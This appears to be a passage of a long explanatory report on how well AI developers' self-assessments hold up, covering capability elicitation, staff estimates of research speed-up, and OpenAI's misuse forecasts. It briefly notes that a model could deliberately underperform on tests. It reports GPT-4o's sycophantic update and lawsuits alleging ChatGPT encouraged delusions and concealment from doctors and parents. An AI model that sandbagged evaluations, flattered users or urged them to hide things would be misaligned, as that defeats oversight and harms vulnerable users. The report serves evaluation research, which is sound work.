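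People disagree about whether further training draws out abilities a model already has or teaches it new ones. If it teaches new ones, an earlier test that found no such ability was accurate for the model at that time. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that most of the gains come from drawing out existing abilities. Its main evidence is that letting a model practise on a few thousand mathematics problems improves it more than showing it millions of worked examples. The article acknowledges that training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new.

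The distinction matters less to someone worried about a stolen model, because the thief gets the ability either way. The amount of training needed matters more, because many more people can obtain a few thousand practice problems than millions of examples.

### How closeness affects the gap

Developers should be better than outsiders at elicitation in some respects. They have the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they can train it further however they like. They also know which earlier methods worked. In METR's GPT-4 study, OpenAI's training added about 25 points to the raw model, and METR's outside work added 8 to a model that OpenAI had already improved. Because the starting points differed, the two figures can't be used to compare skill.

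A team may know a technique and still not use it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and in October 2024 the company reviewed how well it had followed the policy in the first year. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it reported that in some evaluations it might have got "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best).

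Other descriptions of the same shortfall were blunter. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026) quotes a passage from the policy in which Anthropic says that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that there was "significant under-elicitation". Step-by-step prompting had been public since 2022, so Anthropic's evaluators did not need inside knowledge to use it. Anthropic found and published the problem itself, and an outsider reading only the scores could not have found it.

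Deadlines can discourage thorough testing. The same review listed a set of evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late, and the company said it had used the extra time to improve them. Counting such a delay as a failure gives evaluators a reason to stop early.

Habit also affects testers. Before November 2025, low token limits were sensible because most models got stuck quickly and larger budgets rarely changed results. The limits became misleading once newer models could use the extra tokens. AISI had used a budget of 2.5 million tokens to estimate how fast hacking abilities were improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. AISI does not build or sell these models, so this error came from an old testing routine rather than closeness to a product.

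A financial stake could make the gap larger for dangerous capabilities than for useful ones, because a developer welcomes a low score in a test for danger but not in a test of usefulness. A team that investigates only unwelcome scores will fix the bugs that lower its model's programming scores but leave those that lower its hacking scores, even if the same staff run both tests. To prevent this, METR's guidelines ask evaluators to explain every failed run and don't let them lower the total score by excluding or repeating runs. Even diligent testers could underestimate a model that deliberately underperforms.

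Developers' closeness to their models can also lead them to overestimate what the models can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. A model may then do better on benchmarks than on the messier work customers give it.

Outsiders have an advantage over any developer because there are more of them. Kojima and colleagues found their sentence while studying another company's model. OpenAI's staff may have already known a similar trick, since companies don't publish everything their testers find, but outsiders made its effect widely known. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer can have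 a strong team play the attacker, but concludes that no such team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. It recommends that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and keep testing models after release.

### Safety margins

A test will probably miss some of a model's capabilities, so a developer can add a safety margin to the result before deciding whether the model is too dangerous. In an example procedure from METR (2024), evaluators measure the model's time horizon, increase the measured figure to allow for better elicitation and further training, and compare the adjusted figure with a threshold set in advance.

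Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 8-hour hacking tasks, and it measures its new model's horizon at 2 hours. If the company multiplies that result by three to allow for the elicitation gap, the adjusted horizon is 6 hours and it can release the model as planned, but if it multiplies by five, the adjusted horizon is 10 hours and it has to strengthen its safeguards first. Whoever chooses the margin therefore decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards before release.

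That is the main objection to safety margins, and METR partly concedes it. It said it had no overall mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend, and warned that developers might face intense pressure to design new tests that give the result they want. Measurements can help narrow the choice of margin. AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours imply that a larger token budget alone can multiply the horizon by seven, so a threefold or fivefold margin would have been too small for those models.

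When Anthropic reviewed its own shortfalls, it relied on how far its models were below the thresholds. A member of its stress-testing team argued that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. This is plausible for the models of early 2024, but it depends on an estimate of how much the missing techniques would have added, and the best way to find out was to use them.

The review also found that evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer for a sixfold increase in scale that the earlier policy required. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. If that held for Anthropic's models, better elicitation alone could have used up most or all of the buffer.

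A margin is harder to manipulate if the company fixes it before the test and later checks whether it was large enough. METR suggests checking it by asking another team to try to beat the original result and by comparing the model's later performance with the adjusted figure. But a margin that is too large can delay useful models that pose little risk.

METR offered one limit that it considered very conservative. If a model's horizon was below one hour, even with a further fourfold increase in training scale, it seemed unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe by acting autonomously. The most advanced models now exceed an hour on AISI's hacking tasks even with a small token budget, so developers can no longer rely on that limit to conclude that these models are unlikely to pose such a risk.

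## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work

Programmers and researchers at AI companies use their companies' models every day, and most have an impression of how much time this saves them. These impressions can influence safety decisions. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could help its developer build far more capable models before safeguards are ready. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a staff survey as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low. A company could raise a false alarm if its staff overestimate the speed-up, or miss a real danger if they underestimate it.

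To check such an impression, researchers have to time the same kind of work with and without AI. As of May 2026, METR (2026) knew of only one study that had both timed people and asked them how much time they had saved, a study METR itself ran in early 2025.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

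| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' own forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' impression afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even at 2%, the programmers' estimate afterwards would be 22 percentage points too favourable to AI.

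The outside experts did worse, although they had read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, did no better as a group than the economists.

The programmers never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. Some said AI made the work easier, and they may have taken this to mean they were working faster.

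The developers estimated that AI sped up their work when it actually slowed them down, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

The trial tested unusual work, on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and that the programmers knew extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned that AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

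### Why later trials are harder to run

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates.

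Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part in METR's study, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. AI saves 22% of the time overall, but if the programmer withholds those two tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

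Timing also became less reliable, because programmers often did something else while an AI agent worked on their task. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but more people might then refuse to take part. Refusals are likely to increase as models improve and working without them becomes less attractive.

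The later data suggest that programmers have some idea which tasks AI helps with most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. A company's programmers could therefore help it identify the tasks that AI speeds up most, even if they overestimate the speed-up.

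### Using a model and building one

The programmers in the 2025 trial used AI models but had not built them. They were less optimistic than the outside experts, so using AI does not seem to have caused the optimism. Using AI did little to correct it either, since their estimate of the speedup fell only from 24% to 20%. The programmers had also seen the tasks, which may explain why they were closer to the truth than the experts.

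People who build models report larger time savings from AI than other people who use it at work. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked about tasks that suit AI well in *The AI expectations gap*, a survey by Anthropic. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said such a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work.

Attachment to the model could explain part of that difference. But Anthropic's staff also have access to unreleased models, and many write code for a living. People who used AI more reported larger gains in METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. To isolate the effect of having built a model, researchers would have to give the same model and tasks to its developers and to equally practised outsiders, then compare both groups' estimates with measured times.

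METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work. Warnings have generally failed to reduce the curse of knowledge, but METR's staff knew the direction and size of a measured error, which is more useful than a general warning.

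### Work that would otherwise not be done

Staff can defend a high estimate by pointing out that AI lets them do work they would never have attempted without it. A trial that times a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure the value of that work. But staff who count all the time this work would have taken by hand as time saved will usually exaggerate the benefit.

Suppose a researcher has 100 hours a month. An experiment takes her 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, while an interactive chart of her data takes 20 hours without AI and 1 hour with it. Before AI, she ran 10 experiments a month and built no charts. Now she runs 10 experiments and builds 20 charts. This would have taken 500 hours without AI, so she says AI has made her five times as fast.

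If each chart were worth more than two experiments, she would have built charts by hand before she had AI. If each were worth less than an eighth of an experiment, she would do better to spend the hour on experiments now. The 20 charts are therefore worth between 2.5 and 40 experiments, and the value of her month's work has risen by a factor of between 1.25 and 5. Her own estimate is at the top of that range, while a trial limited to her old tasks would find the bottom of it. (If she builds charts because they are fun, the true figure could be even lower.)

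In METR's survey, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed from AI, but median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Even the value estimates may be too high. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more about value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

An individual's gains can also create work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which collects records from companies' programming tools. Individuals kept producing more, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A programmer who says she is faster may be right, but her estimate can leave out the time colleagues spend checking her code.

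The value of extra work does not explain the error in the 2025 trial, because METR asked the programmers about time rather than value, and they chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

### Staff surveys and counts of code

Anthropic's published surveys of its staff have been small. According to METR, the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and the one for Claude Mythos was a poll of 130 people on Slack.

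METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work.

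Companies can also count how much code their staff produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. It acknowledged that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code output can rise even when work slows down. In the 2025 trial, programmers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, but they took longer to finish than they did without AI.

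Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code would imply that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. To avoid counting lines, Epoch AI, a research group, has AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. This method accounts for padded code, but it still counts a change that was barely worth making as hours of work saved.

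In September 2026, Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's first figure for its own work was 26%, the share that it says Claude "leads" (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share does not directly measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise the tasks it leads.

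### Estimating the speed-up at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy, AI has dramatically accelerated progress if the company's models are improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One of its indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not reveal how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that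 Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

METR wrote that review as part of a larger assessment, in which it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

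The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to estimate the speed-up from AI alone. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. One way to reach roughly that number is to attribute 80% of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale, which gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%.

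Staff estimates are much higher, but they describe how much faster people work, not how much faster models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the speedup in people's work should be larger. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power requires 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 after allowing for uncertainty in the first step, then raises the estimate to around 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers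 use up the easy ones.

Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast with internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But her figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on how important labour is assumed to be. If labour accounted for two thirds of discovery instead of half, the range before the final adjustment would be about 3 to 5.

Outsiders had generally expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected much, whereas six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's assessment partly relied on the staff's own impressions, because it drew on employee surveys and about 15 interviews as well as technical data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D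 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 80% attributed to AI rests on measurements rather than employees' beliefs.

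## Which harms developers expected and which occurred

Researchers can't measure the harm safeguards prevent by experiment, as they can measure AI's effect on programmers' speed, because nobody can release the same model to the public both with and without safeguards. The best substitute is to compare the fears a developer published before release with what it found afterwards. OpenAI has published several documents of both kinds, so the record mostly shows how accurate one company's expectations were.

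A forecast of harm can be wrong about the kind of harm, its scale, or its timing. Suppose a company expects criminals to use its new voice model to impersonate bank customers, and prepares for 100 frauds in the first year. If people mostly use the model to harass former partners instead, the company has built its filters for the wrong harm. If there are 10,000 bank frauds, it has too few staff to deal with them. If the frauds begin three years later than expected, it may have already disbanded the team because nothing had happened.

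### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a passage for a page or more, although users often needed several tries to get a good result. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses, and allowed that there could be others:

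- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money

OpenAI therefore withheld the full model and published a version 8% of its size. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and studying the effects of each before publishing the next. It released the full model in November.

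Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size scored 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, trained versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

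These results showed that GPT-2 could produce harmful text, but not that anyone wanted to use it that way. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. The lack of cases was weak evidence about the full model, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. OpenAI could also have missed some misuse, because a spammer who used the model well would have been hard to spot, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

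OpenAI's caution may have prevented some misuse, but it probably wasn't the main reason so little was seen. By August 2019 the company knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, although some of them also released their copies in stages. More likely, GPT-2 was not yet good enough. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable, and a spammer who has to read every message to throw out the bad ones saves little work. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

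Some outside experts thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioning whether the fanfare was warranted. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the research group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so. Etzioni's doubts fit what is known of GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI was also thinking about later models, and in August 2019 it predicted that the problems of large models would grow. It had overestimated the immediate danger, though the next model would show that at least one of its four fears was only premature.

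### What people did with GPT-3

OpenAI began giving programmers access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor, in June 2020. The paper that introduced it had a longer list of possible misuses, which Educative's *Navigating Risks* quotes. The list added abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and the invented stories that con artists use to win people's trust.

The company's preparations were narrower than the list. Its rules and monitoring at first focused on misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that wrote code. After almost two years, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

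OpenAI said it had failed to anticipate some of these misuses and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. It did not say which were which, but its earlier lists give some indication. Spam was on both the 2019 and 2020 lists, so OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm but underestimated how common medical spam would be. Racist role-play is closer to a harm OpenAI missed, because the nearest item on the 2019 list was abusive content for social media, and a person acting out a fantasy with a chatbot may never post it.

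To guard against political propaganda, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. It expected propagandists to use the model for long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. A pilot study that allowed longer texts showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content seem popular, could be the greater danger.

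OpenAI had also misjudged how widely people would use GPT-3. When its staff first worked on the model, they saw it as something for internal research, not a product, so they removed toxic text from its training data less aggressively than they might have.

Outside experts would not necessarily have corrected OpenAI's priorities, because its expectations already drew on both internal and external research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was also concerned with disinformation. It found that GPT-3 wrote extreme headlines more consistently than neutral ones, but had more trouble with longer articles in the style of a particular newspaper. Specialists in propaganda can describe how propagandists might use a model, but they are much less able to predict whether sellers of fake medicine will outnumber them. Someone who had dealt with spam while running an email service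 might have given OpenAI a more useful warning.

The size of the error is uncertain because OpenAI's 2022 account gave no count of each kind of misuse, and OpenAI could count only the people it caught. Government propagandists have more reason than spammers to hide and are better at it, so the feared harm may have been more common than OpenAI's record suggests, though that would not make the medical spam less surprising. Some propagandists may also have stayed away because they knew OpenAI was looking for them.

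### The flattering update to GPT-4o

By April 2025 ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI was regularly adjusting the personality of GPT-4o, the model most of them talked to. On 24 and 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

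A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained what had gone wrong. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. The new score and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

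Before the release, OpenAI had checked the model in several ways.

| Check | What it measured | Result for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No specific test |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
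| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's principles | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sort of feedback that had helped cause it. If people reward a model for agreeing with them, more flattery will raise its ratings in both training and the trial, so the trial will seem to confirm that the training worked.

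The expert testers came closest to noticing the flattery. Some worried about the change in the model's tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery as the problem. Despite their concerns, OpenAI released the update, which had good scores, because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting its automated tests and user trial over its testers.

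This complicates the case for adding outsiders, because insiders with long experience of OpenAI's models sensed the problem, while feedback from ordinary users misled the company. However, the users reported only what they liked and were not asked to forecast anything. OpenAI treated their answers as a measure of what would be good for them.

OpenAI had partly foreseen the harm. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but neither had led to a test that an update had to pass. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Its main error was therefore to underestimate how much harm flattery could do, partly because its picture of the product's users was outdated. OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less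 of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery can do far more damage to someone who is deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

The number of users also affects the size of such a harm. If the update had seriously harmed one weekly user in 100,000, it would have harmed 5,000 people, and a small trial would probably have included none of them. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when it can't measure them precisely.

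### Lawsuits over harm to users

The harms on OpenAI's early lists mostly involved someone using a model against other people, but many recent lawsuits concern harm to the users themselves. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide.

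Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These are allegations, not court findings. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, so the suits are closer to one set of claims than to eight independent ones.

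*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, but accepted that no system can be perfect. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it to learn, find information, build skills or get things done, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures describe typical use, so they are compatible with serious harm to a small number of teenagers who use it for hours.

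Other governments have made similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia did so in September. In *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, Klibanoff (2026) reported a suit by Texas on 23 October. There are also dozens of private suits, including one by the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy. They allege that before she died, GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

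Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuits would not prove that OpenAI failed to foresee the harm. The plaintiffs cite whistleblowers and others inside the company as evidence that it should have known of the dangers, and they present flattery and imitated emotion as ways to keep people using the product. By their account, OpenAI saw the risk and accepted it, so better forecasting would have made no difference. OpenAI, however, called the effects of its GPT-4o update unintended. If the suits go to trial, internal documents may show what its staff expected and when.

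The lawsuits also can't show how common these harms are. ChatGPT has so many users that some would have had a crisis whatever it told them, and people it helped through a crisis have no reason to sue. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or who used versions with different safeguards, to measure its effect.

Courts may have to consider harms that states predict as well as harms that have already occurred. Some of the states suing OpenAI want limits on AI models that improve themselves unless their developers can show that the models' aims match human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

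### Warnings that events supported

Spam is the clearest example of an early warning from OpenAI that came true, although the company expected it one model too soon and then underestimated how common it would be. The 2020 warning about fraudulent essays also seems to have been right. People were using ChatGPT for homework within a day of its launch, although not all help with homework is cheating.

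In cybersecurity, the evidence is more mixed. By 2025, OpenAI was checking whether its most advanced models could help with severe cyberattacks. The states' complaints of October 2026 warn of AI agents that commit computer crimes, and cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This supports the view that OpenAI was watching for the right kind of harm, but doesn't show whether it was right about the size, because its framework is meant for far larger harms.

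Warnings about biological weapons are even harder to score because the feared event is so rare. Suppose a developer says that its model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If that is right and there is no other source of risk, the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence against the warning.

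### Why a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

When a developer warns of a harm and then takes precautions, people see only what happens with the precautions in place:

harm that occurs = (harm without precautions) × (1 − share prevented)

Suppose the company with the voice model predicts 1,000 bank frauds a month, adds a check on callers' identities, and then sees 50 a month. If its forecast was right, the check prevents 95% of frauds, but if the check is useless, the forecast was 20 times too high. Fifty frauds a month is consistent with both explanations and many in between.

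A developer that prevents many of the harms it warns of can look like a poor forecaster even if it is a good one. For example, a developer might warn of 13 harms, of which 8 would occur if it did nothing. If it prevents 6 of those 8, only 2 of the 13 occur, along with 2 harms it never thought of.

| | With the precautions | If the developer had done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that came true | 2 of 13 (15%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
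| Harms that the developer had foreseen | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

A critic who counted only the harms that occurred would conclude that the developer warns of far too many harms and still misses half of those that happen. The developer's record would look worse the better its precautions worked, because the harms it prevented would look like false alarms. Lawsuits and news reports add to this effect because they record harms that were not prevented.

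A developer can also use this argument as an excuse, since it can claim to have prevented any harm that didn't occur. To be credible, it needs evidence that the precaution had an effect. The hundreds of actors that OpenAI stopped show that people did try to misuse GPT-3, but some may have moved to another model, so stopping them did not necessarily prevent the harm. The pilot study of longer texts was a more direct test, because OpenAI relaxed a precaution and looked at what changed. Very little did, so that precaution can't explain why OpenAI saw less propaganda than it had feared.

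Developers can't safely run such a trial for the worst dangers. OpenAI tightened its security because of the possible hacking abilities of the model Astra. If no disaster follows, the warning may have been exaggerated or the precautions may have worked. The same doubt applies to GPT-2, but much less to the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI released it without any precaution aimed at flattery and users showed within days that the tests had missed the problem. Evidence about developers' foresight is therefore strongest for harms they did little to prevent, but they were also most likely to have underestimated those harms.

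## Developer-run and independent tests compared

Forecasts of harm are hard to score because precautions change the outcome. Test results are easier to check, since someone with no stake in a product can test it again. In some fields outside AI, researchers have collected enough tests by makers and by outsiders to compare their average results.

### Teaching programmes

The What Works Clearinghouse is a US government archive of carefully selected studies of teaching programmes. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used it to compare studies that a programme's developer ran or paid for with independent studies of the same programme. On average, the developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large, after adjusting for other differences between studies.

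Education researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations of pupils' scores. If independent studies find that a programme raises scores by 0.20, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th, a typical developer's study would report 0.34, enough to reach the 63rd. A school could easily choose this programme over a better one that independent researchers had correctly measured at 0.25.

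The comparison within programmes uses only a small part of the archive. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* describes a 2019 draft of the study that covered 73 studies by developers and 96 independent ones. Only 18 programmes had both kinds.

### Tools for predicting violence

Psychiatrists and prison staff use standard checklists to judge how likely someone is to become violent. If a checklist performs well, its designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, combined 83 studies of nine such tools, covering 30,165 people. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool gave a moderate or high rating to someone who went on to offend, divided by the same odds for someone who did not. A tool no better than chance scores 1.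 The average was 6.22 in studies that a designer of the tool helped write and 3.08 in the rest.

Suppose a tool gives a moderate or high rating to 40% of the people who never offend. A ratio of 3.08 would mean that it gives the same rating to 67% of those who do offend, and a ratio of 6.22 would mean 81%.

Designers contributed only 12 of the 104 samples of people in these studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It also depends on where researchers draw the line between safe and dangerous. When Singh and colleagues grouped moderate-risk people with the low-risk ones, they found no clear difference between designers and outsiders. One earlier review found that designers got better results. Another, written by people who had designed two of the tools, found that they did not.

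### A hospital warning system

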